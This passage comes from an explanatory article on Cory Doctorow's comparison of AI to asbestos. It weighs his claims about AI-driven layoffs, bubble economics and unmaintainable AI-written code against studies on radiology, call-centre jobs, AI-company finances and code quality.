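# Cory Doctorow's comparison of AI to asbestos

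## What Doctorow said, and why he thinks AI is being installed

Cory Doctorow is a science fiction author, journalist and blogger, and a longtime contributor to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. He coined the word "enshittification" to describe how online platforms get worse. Since 2025 he has compared artificial intelligence to asbestos, a mineral fibre that builders put in walls for much of the twentieth century. Breathing it causes cancer, so later owners have had to pay to remove it.

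The comparison sums up Doctorow's argument about monopoly and work. He thinks the big technology companies are overselling AI to hold up their share prices, and that employers believe the sales pitch and are dismissing people whose jobs the software cannot do. He expects most of the AI companies to fail and other people to spend decades clearing up after them.

### The phrase and its history

Doctorow compared software to asbestos before he compared AI to it. His *Machine learning's crumbling foundations* (2021), a post on his blog, Pluralistic, is about what programmers call technical debt, the future work a piece of software will need because of how it was written or patched. He wrote that even careful programmers build on insecure libraries (ready-made components) or connect their work to insecure databases, and that the accumulated residue had been flaking off for years, "Like asbestos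 in the walls". Most of the post is about machine learning, which he faulted for training models on poor data and then grading them against the same data, but he used the asbestos comparison for the old code underneath. By then the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain had compared AI in medicine to asbestos, as the Berkman Klein Center (2020) noted.

Doctorow's earliest known use of the image for AI is in *AI can't do your job* (2025), published on 18 March 2025. The post responded to Elon Musk's job cuts in the US government, which came with a chatbot for the remaining staff. Doctorow cast Musk as the salesman, the United States as the gullible boss and the federal worker as the person out of a job. He wrote that replacing skilled officials this way amounted to "filling the American government's walls with asbestos", so that nobody could later touch the agencies without making thousands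 of people sick. He linked the sentence to his 2021 post and put the words "asbestos in the walls" in the new post's web address. Doctorow (2026) still linked to the new post in August 2026 to explain why employers replace people with software that does the job badly.

In September 2025, Doctorow extended the image from the government to society at large. On the 11th, in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), he wrote that "we" were "busily filling the walls of society with digital asbestos". A week later he gave the Nordlander Memorial Lecture at Cornell University, which he called his first speech about AI. A student asked whether he really meant that a third of the stock market was in seven AI companies with no route to profit, and that the crash would bring down the economy. Doctorow said yes, and the student asked what anyone could do about it.

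Doctorow's answer is known from his own account, *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, which he posted on his blog on 27 September. He summarised the thesis of a book he had just drafted and finished with the sentence that people now quote: "AI is the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society". He added that our descendants would be digging it out for generations. Since he was paraphrasing himself nine days after the event, it is safest to credit the wording to the blog. The post links to his article of 27 May, *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers* (2025), which makes the argument about labour that the phrase sums up but doesn't mention asbestos.

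Doctorow spoke at the University of Washington on 4 December 2025 and put the text online the next day as *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. He called AI "the asbestos in the walls of our technological society" and said the finance industry and "tech monopolists run amok" had put it there. In September he had said "we" were shoveling it in. He also shortened his estimate of how long the digging out would take, from generations to "a generation or more". The Guardian published an essay adapted from the speech in January 2026. A beSpacific blog post with the same headline as the essay, *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, includes an extract with the asbestos sentence unchanged.

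On 6 January 2026, between the speech and the essay, Doctorow published a post called *Code is a liability (not an asset)*. In it he repeated the September sentence almost verbatim and linked back to it, but this time the asbestos in the walls was computer code. He wrote that managers are delighted that AI produces 10,000 times more code than a programmer, but do not see that they will have to maintain all of it. He suggested "digital asbestos removal" as one of the millions of jobs that AI's promoters promised it would create.

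Doctorow therefore uses the phrase to make two claims. In the March 2025 post and both speeches, the asbestos is AI that employers have installed in place of people, and the harm comes when the AI goes away and nobody is left who can do the work. In January 2026, as in 2021, the asbestos is code, which stays in use whatever happens to the company that sold the tool. The claim about workers depends on a crash among AI companies, but badly built software would keep causing trouble even in a boom, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

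### Centaurs, reverse centaurs and the 2026 book

The book Doctorow had drafted, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, came out on 23 June 2026, according to *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. He told his Seattle audience that the December speech was the book's whole thesis in forty minutes.

In automation theory, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a tireless body. Doctorow's examples include driving a car and using autocomplete. A reverse centaur is a person made to serve a machine at the machine's pace. His standard example is the Amazon delivery driver, who works under cameras and loses points for looking the wrong way. The driver is there because the van cannot drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch, and the work wears the driver out.

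In Doctorow's radiology example, the same software can produce either. Doctorow, who was being treated for cancer at the time, said he would be delighted if his hospital bought a program that gave its radiologists a second opinion on every scan. A doctor who used to read 100 X-rays a day might read 98, because some would need another look, and the hospital would catch more tumours at slightly higher cost. That doctor would be a centaur. But he imagines the software being sold as a way to dismiss nine-tenths of the radiologists and have the rest approve the machine's diagnoses at the machine's speed. He argues that the radiologist who signs off is there to take the blame when the program misses something, a role he calls an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from the writer Dan Davies.

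Doctorow counts himself among the people AI helps. He wanted to quote something he had heard on a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he ran 30 hours of audio through Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download, and found the passage. He contrasts this with a freelance writer whose name appeared on nearly all of a 64-page newspaper supplement, including a summer reading list full of books that do not exist. One person could not have written so much without a chatbot, whether or not anyone had ordered him to use one.

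The two men differ in how much control they have, a distinction Doctorow has emphasized more over time. He told Lacy, in the interview *Cory Doctorow* for the British magazine Red Pepper, that you are a centaur when you choose to use the technology, even if it is a spell checker or a bicycle, and a reverse centaur when somebody recruits you as a peripheral. A description of the book by its publisher, Verso, appears in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026) and adds a programmer reviewing impossible quantities of AI-written code to the usual examples of drivers and warehouse staff.

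The slogan "AI is the asbestos" is broader than Doctorow's argument, which does not condemn the technology itself. In Seattle he said that without the investment mania, people would have been pleasantly surprised by most of these tools and called them "plugins". *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026), a Harvard Gazette profile, introduced him as someone who wants readers to be angry at tech monopoly but not blindly terrified of AI. *AI doomerism is misplaced* (Farah, 2026), a Salon interview, gave similar prominence to his view that AI's dominance is not inevitable. He objects to AI that a boss installs because an investor wants a return, on terms the worker has no say in. That presumably excludes a transcription program on his own laptop.

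### Where enshittification comes in

Doctorow's explanation of why companies would install AI on those terms begins with the theory for which he was already famous. He published a book-length version, *Enshittification*, in October 2025, and the University of Utah's Tanner Humanities Center summarises one part of it as a "three-stage collapse of digital platforms". In the first stage, a platform treats its users well, often at a loss, until it is hard for them to leave. Its owners then make the service worse for users to please business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers depend on the platform too, the owners give them a worse deal as well and keep the proceeds.

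Owners were presumably greedy in the good years too, so greed alone does not explain why products got worse when they did. Doctorow argues that owners used to be restrained: rivals could take their customers, regulators could fine them, users could defend themselves with tools like ad blockers, and employees could refuse to build the worst ideas. As these constraints weaken, owners can make a product worse without facing consequences.

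AI directly affects the last constraint, the employees. Doctorow wrote in May 2025 that tech bosses pampered their programmers because they were scarce and losing them was very expensive. Some programmers also felt a duty to the people who used their software. In the Seattle speech, he recalled a 2018 revolt by Google staff over a Pentagon drone project, which he said cost the company ten billion dollars. He argues that AI can remove this obstacle for bosses even if it only frightens such workers rather than replacing them, because every dismissed programmer is a warning to those who keep their jobs. His main evidence is a New York Times report by Noam Scheiber on Amazon, where coders said they had gone from writing software to checking what AI had written, with quotas they could not meet without it. Amazon said that AI was there to assist them. The coders' testimony supports the claim that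 work sped up and got duller. It cannot show that the company wanted weaker employees rather than cheaper software, which Doctorow infers from how Amazon treats its warehouse workers.

### The growth-stock argument

Doctorow also connects monopoly to AI through the stock market, and his argument relies more on this connection. He had made part of the case before the asbestos comparison, complaining in March 2023 that "massive incumbents" were inflating the AI bubble, whereas the internet of the 1990s had been cheap to enter and had frightened the big companies of its day (Doctorow, 2023). He gives the full argument in the Seattle speech.

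Doctorow's argument starts with a company that already dominates its market. Google has about 90% of the search market, and Doctorow says it also pays Apple more than $20 billion a year not to build a competing search engine (formally, the money makes Google the default search engine on Apple's devices). A company with that much of a market can't grow much by taking the rest, but its share price may depend on the expectation that it will keep growing.

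Investors express that expectation in the price-to-earnings ratio, which is the value of a company's shares divided by its yearly profit. The ratio is high for growth stocks, whose buyers expect the company to keep expanding, and low for mature companies. Doctorow's examples are Target, the American retail chain, at 10, and Amazon at 36. He loosely describes these figures as the value the market puts on each dollar a company "brings in", though the ratio is based on profit, not sales.

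Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year, and investors who had valued it the way they value Amazon suddenly start valuing it the way they value Target, even though nothing about the business has changed.

| | At 36 times earnings | At 10 times earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole company | $36 billion | $10 billion |
| Value of an employee's shares, once worth $360,000 | $360,000 | $100,000 |
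| New shares needed to buy a $3.6 billion rival, relative to those already issued | 10% | 36% |

The company has lost 72% of its value, a little under the "75% or more" that Doctorow mentions. It would have to earn 3.6 times as much to get back to its old price at the new multiple.

He thinks the real damage is in the lower rows of the table. A growth company such as Amazon can pay for staff and acquisitions in its own shares, which it creates by typing zeroes into a spreadsheet, while Target has to get dollars from customers or lenders, so Amazon tends to outbid Target. He exaggerates how free this money is, since every new share dilutes the holdings of existing shareholders. But the dilution is mild at a high share price and gets worse as the price falls, so his point still holds. After a re-rating, key employees leave because their pay has collapsed, and the company must pay cash to replace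 them just when it most needs people who could make it grow again.

Doctorow cites Facebook to show that executives have reason to fear this. In early 2022 the company reported slightly slower American growth than it had expected, and its market value fell by about $240 billion in a day, the largest one-day fall for any company up to then. The case is good evidence for the fear but weaker evidence for the remedy, because investors sold even though Facebook already had a new story to tell. In October 2021 it had renamed itself Meta and bet on the metaverse, a planned virtual world.

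Still, he says such companies reach for a new story. Over the past decade or so they have promoted online video, cryptocurrency, NFTs (tradable digital certificates), the metaverse and now AI. Doctorow (2026), summarising his book in May, placed AI in "a lineage of pump-and-dump swindles", schemes in which insiders talk up an asset so that they can sell it at a high price. In the speech he was more careful and did not accuse tech bosses of making bets they planned to lose. He said they would be glad to build a metaverse that worked, but their first aim was to keep investors believing in growth until the next story came along.

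AI's growth story, in Doctorow's account, is that an employer dismisses a worker, keeps half the salary and pays the other half to the AI company. In his hospital example, the hospital saves $20 million on radiologists, keeps $10 million and pays $10 million to the software firm. He says the bank Morgan Stanley arrives at a growth story worth $13 trillion by multiplying this across the economy. He thinks programmers are a prized target because they are expensive and because, if a machine can replace them, investors will believe it can replace anybody. Illustrators earn so little that dismissing all of them would make almost no difference to an AI company's accounts, so he regards image generators as advertising. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (October 2026), he said more generally that AI appeals to investors because, if they can "swap expertise for money", they no longer have to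 woo the one pharmacologist who understands some narrow field.

Doctorow persuasively explains why large companies would oversell AI without assuming a conspiracy. Executives hold shares whose value depends on expected growth. This explanation fits Google and Meta, the mature monopolists his theory describes, better than OpenAI, a young company with no saturated market behind it. The argument applies to OpenAI mainly through its backers. Doctorow points to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with computing that the two companies booked as a ten-billion-dollar investment and then as revenue. This argument covers only the sellers. To explain why employers buy AI, Doctorow says that bosses resent workers who can talk back and so believe any salesman who offers to remove them. He gives much less evidence for this than for his argument about share prices.

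A seller's motive also doesn't settle whether the product works. A monopolist short of growth would promote a useful invention as loudly as a useless one, and would probably find it easier. Doctorow's own favourite example, the telecoms company WorldCom, shows this. WorldCom raised billions by fraud to lay fibre-optic cable, and its chief executive went to prison, but some of that cable now carries Doctorow's home internet connection at two gigabits a second. The growth-stock argument is a reason to discount AI companies' forecasts about their own products. It doesn't show that AI cannot do the jobs employers are giving it, which Doctorow's comparison to asbestos also requires.

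## The claim about jobs: workers dismissed, then the AI switched off

When Doctorow applies the asbestos image to jobs, he is predicting that some work will eventually go undone. Doctorow gave the whole argument in one long sentence of his September 2025 post. It has four premises:

1. AI cannot do the worker's job.
2. AI salesmen persuade employers to replace the worker anyway.
3. The AI bubble bursts, and the companies that run the foundation models (the large, general-purpose models on which many AI products depend) shut them off.
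4. By then the worker has retrained, retired or given up looking for work, and the employer cannot get anyone back.

Doctorow concludes that nobody will be left to do the job. That would follow even if the AI were excellent, as long as somebody switched it off. His explanation for the shutdown does depend on the AI being bad, because software that did the work well would earn money, and its makers would have less reason to shut it down.

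### Whether AI can do the job

Doctorow's main example is radiology, where he would welcome AI as a second opinion but fears its use to replace nine in ten radiologists. He expects that replacement to fail because of "automation blindness", the inability to stay alert for things that rarely happen. He cites American airport screeners, who spot water bottles all day but miss the guns that government testers carry through.

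The best evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were slightly rarer in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but chance could explain that difference.

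*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, reports that the reading workload was also 44% lower with AI in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Standard screening of 100 women takes 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, so most women in the AI group would have had one human reader instead of two.

This fits neither of Doctorow's arrangements. He said a useful assistant might not cut costs, but here the software found more cancers with a little over half the reading. But a 44% reduction in reading is much less than nine in ten, a radiologist still looked at every scan, and reading screening mammograms is only part of a radiologist's job. Breast radiologists are also in short supply, so a hospital would have other uses for the hours it saved.

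His worry about vigilance has some support. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of scans correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced ones rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. But the experimenters had planted errors in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more than a real system would make. The Swedish trial is a better guide to clinical practice. If its radiologists had been overlooking cancers because the software missed them, more cancers should have surfaced between screenings, but they didn't.

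There is also evidence that AI can do some of these tasks alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of 115,973 cases, found that the software detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, although it would also have called back more women for further tests (6.5% against 5.5%). Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This fits poorly with Doctorow's view that AI is a good assistant but a hopeless replacement.

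Still, completing some of a worker's tasks is not the same as doing the whole job. The clearest figures on the difference come from OpenAI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated that in October its agents (AI programs that carry out work in many steps) completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. In an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

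On these figures, Doctorow is right that AI cannot do a researcher's job. His explanation, that AI is a "word-guessing program", is less convincing, because it gives no reason to expect the success rate to double in seven months. Employers can also dismiss people without having software that can do a whole job. If software takes over half of everyone's tasks, five people can do the work of ten, and the other five can lose their jobs.

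### Dismissals so far

Institutions do buy AI that doesn't work. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez writes that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The program wasn't meant to replace clinicians, so this example shows only that a salesman can sell bad software to a hospital.

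The usual source for dismissals is a count by Goldman Sachs economists, who found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). By comparison, a US Labor Department survey counted 7.4 million workers who lost their jobs for all reasons from 2023 through 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

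The Goldman count is too low in that it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could be too high if companies are blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Monthly counts also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. In Seattle, Doctorow said that bosses were "mass-firing productive workers". AI-related dismissals are happening, but "mass" overstates the scale these figures show.

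Call centres should show the effect early, since most of the work is conversation. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, put global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office employment, but since ChatGPT's launch it has stalled or declined while other office employment has kept growing.

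The Philippines is an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI may even help offshore workers, because AI translation makes it easier to trade labour between countries. Other researchers told the magazine that AI's weaknesses would keep call centres in business.

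So employers are replacing some people, though more slowly than Doctorow suggests. These figures don't measure how well the AI did the work afterwards, so they can't distinguish a layoff that followed a good decision from one that followed a salesman's lie. In April, Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, offered a third possibility, that employers were moving the money for those roles to AI whether or not AI was replacing the roles themselves. In that case an employer might cut staff to pay for AI without asking whether it could do their work, which comes close to what Doctorow fears.

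### Whether the AI will be switched off

Doctorow's account of growth stocks explains why companies would oversell AI, but the models would disappear only if the companies also ran out of money. Doctorow wrote that they "can't be profitable". He said early web companies also lost money, but their costs fell with each generation of technology and each new customer helped their finances. By his account, each generation of AI models costs more than the last, and each new customer adds to the losses. He cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that the industry took in $45 billion a year, and an estimate from the consultants Bain & Co that it would need $2 trillion by 2030 to make its investments pay.

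Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since disclosed its finances in order to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is almost three-quarters of the annual revenue that Doctorow's source had estimated for the whole industry. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion over the same nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.

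The operating result, which leaves out such adjustments, is a better test of his claim, and it shows that "can't be profitable" was too strong. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. That loss was about three cents per dollar of its $17 billion revenue. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that most of the revenue came from customers who pay by the amount of data the models process, so heavy users pay more.

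The danger now is Anthropic's spending commitments. It has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although only $70 billion falls due in the next 12 months. It can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing very fast, and its growth slowed in the third quarter.

A critic of Doctorow had already separated these two questions. *The "dogshit economics" of AI according to Cory Doctorow*, a point-by-point reply on neonvagabond.xyz to his September post, agrees that AI is a bubble and predicts a crash, but argues that answering each query can be profitable. Independent hosts sell access to open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and charge close to what the big laboratories do, even though they have no reason to subsidise their customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures suggesting margins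 of about 80% over the cost of its chips. OpenAI reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024 with 500 million monthly users, most of whom paid nothing, so it could have broken even by earning another $10 a year from each. The essay attributes the coming crash to spending in pursuit of superintelligence, which companies could cut without turning off the models they already have.

The essay is persuasive about queries, but a company can make money on every query and still go bankrupt if it has ordered too many data centres. Doctorow expects the end to begin when investors see no return and stop supplying money. That would halt construction of new data centres, but it would not by itself stop companies from running models for paying customers.

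Doctorow gives conflicting accounts of what would be left if the largest AI companies did fail. He told his Seattle audience that society would go "from dysfunctional AI systems to nothing". Shortly before, he had listed what would survive the crash, including cheap chips and open-source models that could transcribe audio, describe images and summarise documents on an ordinary laptop. Both statements can be true only if the surviving models are too weak for the work that employers had given to the big ones.

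The essay on neonvagabond.xyz gives a reason to doubt that they are. It points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have built advanced models without the budgets of the big American companies. Its author, who uses AI heavily for programming, put the cost of a session lasting several days on Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder at about $8. One programmer's experience doesn't prove that open models could take over all the work employers had given to closed ones, but programming is much harder than transcribing audio. An employer whose supplier went bankrupt could probably switch to an open model and lose only some quality.

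The strongest open models need servers rather than laptops, but Doctorow forecasts that second-hand AI chips would sell for ten cents on the dollar. In the same essay, he expects new companies to buy them and sell AI at a profit. New open models might become scarce after a crash, since their makers also need money to train them, but the existing ones would still run. The claim that the AI will go away has the least support of the four premises.

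### Whether the workers can come back

neonvagabond.xyz also disputes what the essay calls Doctorow's "AI as arsenic" concern, getting the poison wrong. It argues that companies notice within a few months to a year when AI cannot replace people, and then reverse course. It calls this the "Klarna Effect", a name it takes from the AI critic Gary Marcus, after the Swedish payments company, and adds the language-learning app Duolingo as another case. If whole occupations did empty out, the essay says, vacancies would attract new workers and employers would train them.

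The examples show that some bosses correct their mistakes while they can still rehire the workers, but not how many people got their jobs back, and the essay gives no numbers. The examples also come from businesses whose customers can complain. Nobody at the hospitals with the sepsis program had noticed how badly it performed, because each clinician saw its alerts one patient at a time. Where failures are that hard to see, an employer could take much longer than a year to reverse its decision.

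There is better evidence of what happens to the dismissed workers in the meantime. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find new work than other displaced workers, Lichtenberg reports. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. That is serious harm, but employers can still rehire people who are looking for work. In Revelio's data for middle-income countries, half of the call-centre workers who move end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Presumably many would return for a better offer.

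Doctorow's premise fits older workers best. Consider Americans who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it. In January 2026, 72.9% of the 25-to-54-year-olds among them had work again, but the share was only 57.3% for people between 55 and 64, and 38.6% for anyone older. These figures cover layoffs of every kind, but they suggest that a company that dismisses its oldest staff may permanently lose them and their process knowledge, meaning the know-how nobody wrote down.

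So far, AI seems to be keeping young people out of jobs more than pushing experienced people out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records to compare the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 across occupations. In the occupations most exposed to AI, it was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, mainly because employers were hiring fewer young workers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. This is nearly the reverse of Doctorow's claim that bosses want to get rid of senior programmers first. The shortage he predicts could still happen, more slowly, if experienced workers retire and employers have trained nobody to replace them.

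Skills can also fade among people who keep their jobs. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, published in 2025, that compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The centres had kept the AI, although some readers have taken the study as a test of what happens when doctors lose it.

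If the software caused that drop, the problem Doctorow describes is worse than he says, because the staff who remain after the dismissals would also be less able to take over. But the study had no control group, and a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the drop. It covers three months of exposure, so it cannot show whether the skill returns with practice.

How long a shortage would last depends on how long it takes to train replacements. A new American radiologist needs about nine years of medical school and training, while a call-centre worker can start within weeks. If hospitals dismissed nine-tenths of the 32,000 radiologists Doctorow counts in the United States, and those doctors scattered, patients would suffer for years. But employment is falling in call centres, while breast radiologists are in short supply.

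### Bursting the bubble early

Doctorow told the worried student at Cornell that the only useful response was to puncture the bubble as soon as possible, before more "social and economic debt" built up. He thought the crash was "already locked in". He said a different government might soften it by guaranteeing people jobs, but he did not expect that from Donald Trump. In Seattle he said that to puncture the bubble, critics should attack the belief that AI can do people's jobs, because that belief brings in the investment. Campaigns against deepfakes or AI art, he said, would cost the companies almost nothing.

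The advice follows if a crash is certain and every month of delay adds irreversible dismissals. The evidence on rehiring weakens the second condition. A crash might also cause the dismissals he wants to prevent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. The bank expects most AI layoffs to wait for the next recession. Employers would then be short of money just as open-weight models and second-hand chips became cheap. Construction workers would suffer too. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend.

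A bigger crash later could be worse in all these ways, so Doctorow may still be right about the timing. But he does not compare the harm of a recession now with the harm that builds up while the boom continues, which he would have to do to show this.

Doctorow also wants to restore sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate one contract with all its employers. He says the Taft-Hartley Act took this right from most American workers in the late 1940s, and that Hollywood's writers, who still have it, used it to win their strike. Such a contract could restrict how employers use AI to replace people, whether or not the AI companies survive.

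## The claim about software: code that nobody can maintain

Doctorow's warning about code doesn't depend on a crash, unlike his warning about jobs. He makes the full case in his January 2026 post, *Code is a liability (not an asset)*.

### Why Doctorow calls code a liability

Doctorow starts by classing what a program can do as an asset, because a company can earn money from it, and the code itself as a liability, because the company has to pay to keep it working. A software business profits only while the program's abilities bring in more than its upkeep costs.

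Doctorow says managers underestimate how much upkeep code needs because it has no moving parts and so doesn't seem to wear out. But the world around it changes. One of his examples is software that works out where a device is. Phone companies first used it for billing, and it was later built into navigation apps and services for finding lost or stolen phones. When the software couldn't pinpoint a device, it often reported the middle of the area where the device might be. For some devices that area was the whole continental United States, and the middle was a house in Kansas. Dozens of furious strangers, some of them armed, turned up there to demand their phones. The default had once been harmless, and programmers have had to fix versions of the same fault repeatedly.

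Doctorow distinguishes writing code, making a program that runs well, from software engineering, making one that "fails well" and that other people can understand and adapt. An engineer has to ask where the data comes from, what other systems use the results, and how all of that might change. He says AI can't do this because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and widening the window is expensive. Experienced programmers also have a feel for where trouble will appear, which he says no model can learn from existing code. He concludes that managers who use AI to produce 10,000 times as much code are increasing their liability by the same factor.

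He makes two exceptions. A one-off conversion of a batch of files to another format requires no thought about other systems, and he calls such work "ripe for automation". He also accepts that experienced programmers can use AI well for routine code if they choose when to use it and have time to check the result. He objects when an employer demands more code than anyone could check, which turns the programmer into a reverse centaur.

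The failures Doctorow describes, including the collapse of Southwest Airlines' computers at Christmas 2022, occurred in older systems built by people. They show that code is expensive to maintain, but not that AI makes the problem worse. AI could make it worse by writing code that is harder to maintain than a person's, or by writing more code.

### The 95% calculation

In the post, Doctorow also calculates how reliable AI agents would be. He says Microsoft wants to divide errands such as booking a train and a hotel among dozens of chatbots, each of which it hopes to make 95% reliable. He correctly says that two such steps in a row would succeed 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), but then says that with "a couple dozen" the chance of success "rounds to zero". With 24 steps, the errand would still succeed about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). It would take 90 steps to bring the chance below 1%.

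A 29% chance of success is too low for booking a train, so his objection to that design still holds. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. If a check caught and repaired half of the errors at each step, all 24 steps would succeed 54% of the time, and if it caught and repaired nine in ten, they would succeed 89% of the time. Programmers can test code before they use it, so the amount of checking matters at least as much as the reliability of each step.

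### How much more code there is

The largest study of output, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), combined records of AI use with the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. However, MIT Sloan reports that developers using AI started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

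An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as many commits, far short of 10,000 times as much code. The researchers attribute the gap between commits and releases to human bottlenecks, which supports Doctorow's view that writing code is only part of the job. The gap also limits the damage, because a company can safely delete code that nobody uses.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of employer Doctorow has in mind. In June 2025 the technology chief of a business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers estimated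 that AI had raised each user's output by about 46%, though developers chose when to start using it.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, whereas developers would have had to undo more of the extra code if it had been breaking things immediately. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence about old systems, which are Doctorow's main concern. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

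### Whether the code is worse

Hao He also led an earlier study of open-source projects. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The side effects lasted longer. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30.3%, and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 41.6%. (The paper's discussion also mentions a 25% rise in complexity, but its main results give the higher figure.)

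The paper cites Doctorow's post for the idea that all code is a liability, and most of its findings fit the simpler version of his argument, that AI produces more code and therefore more upkeep. After adjusting for project size, the researchers found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. They also estimated that doubling a project's complexity would cut the amount of code added later by about 65%, though only a modest part of the extra complexity came from the way AI writes code. The data end in August 2025, so they cover earlier tools than those in use now.

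A controlled experiment found no such penalty. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 people, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, either with or without an AI assistant. New participants then each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality. The experiment directly tested whether someone else can take over the code, but it covered only one application and took place in late 2024, before agents that write whole features on their own had become common.

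In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined newer code, scanning 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 GitHub projects. They found that about 9% introduced at least one problem. Most of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The figure was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old, which suggests developers either fix a problem early or leave it.

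The AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues analysed only these commits, so they cannot show whether people would have left fewer problems.

### Whether AI can maintain its own code

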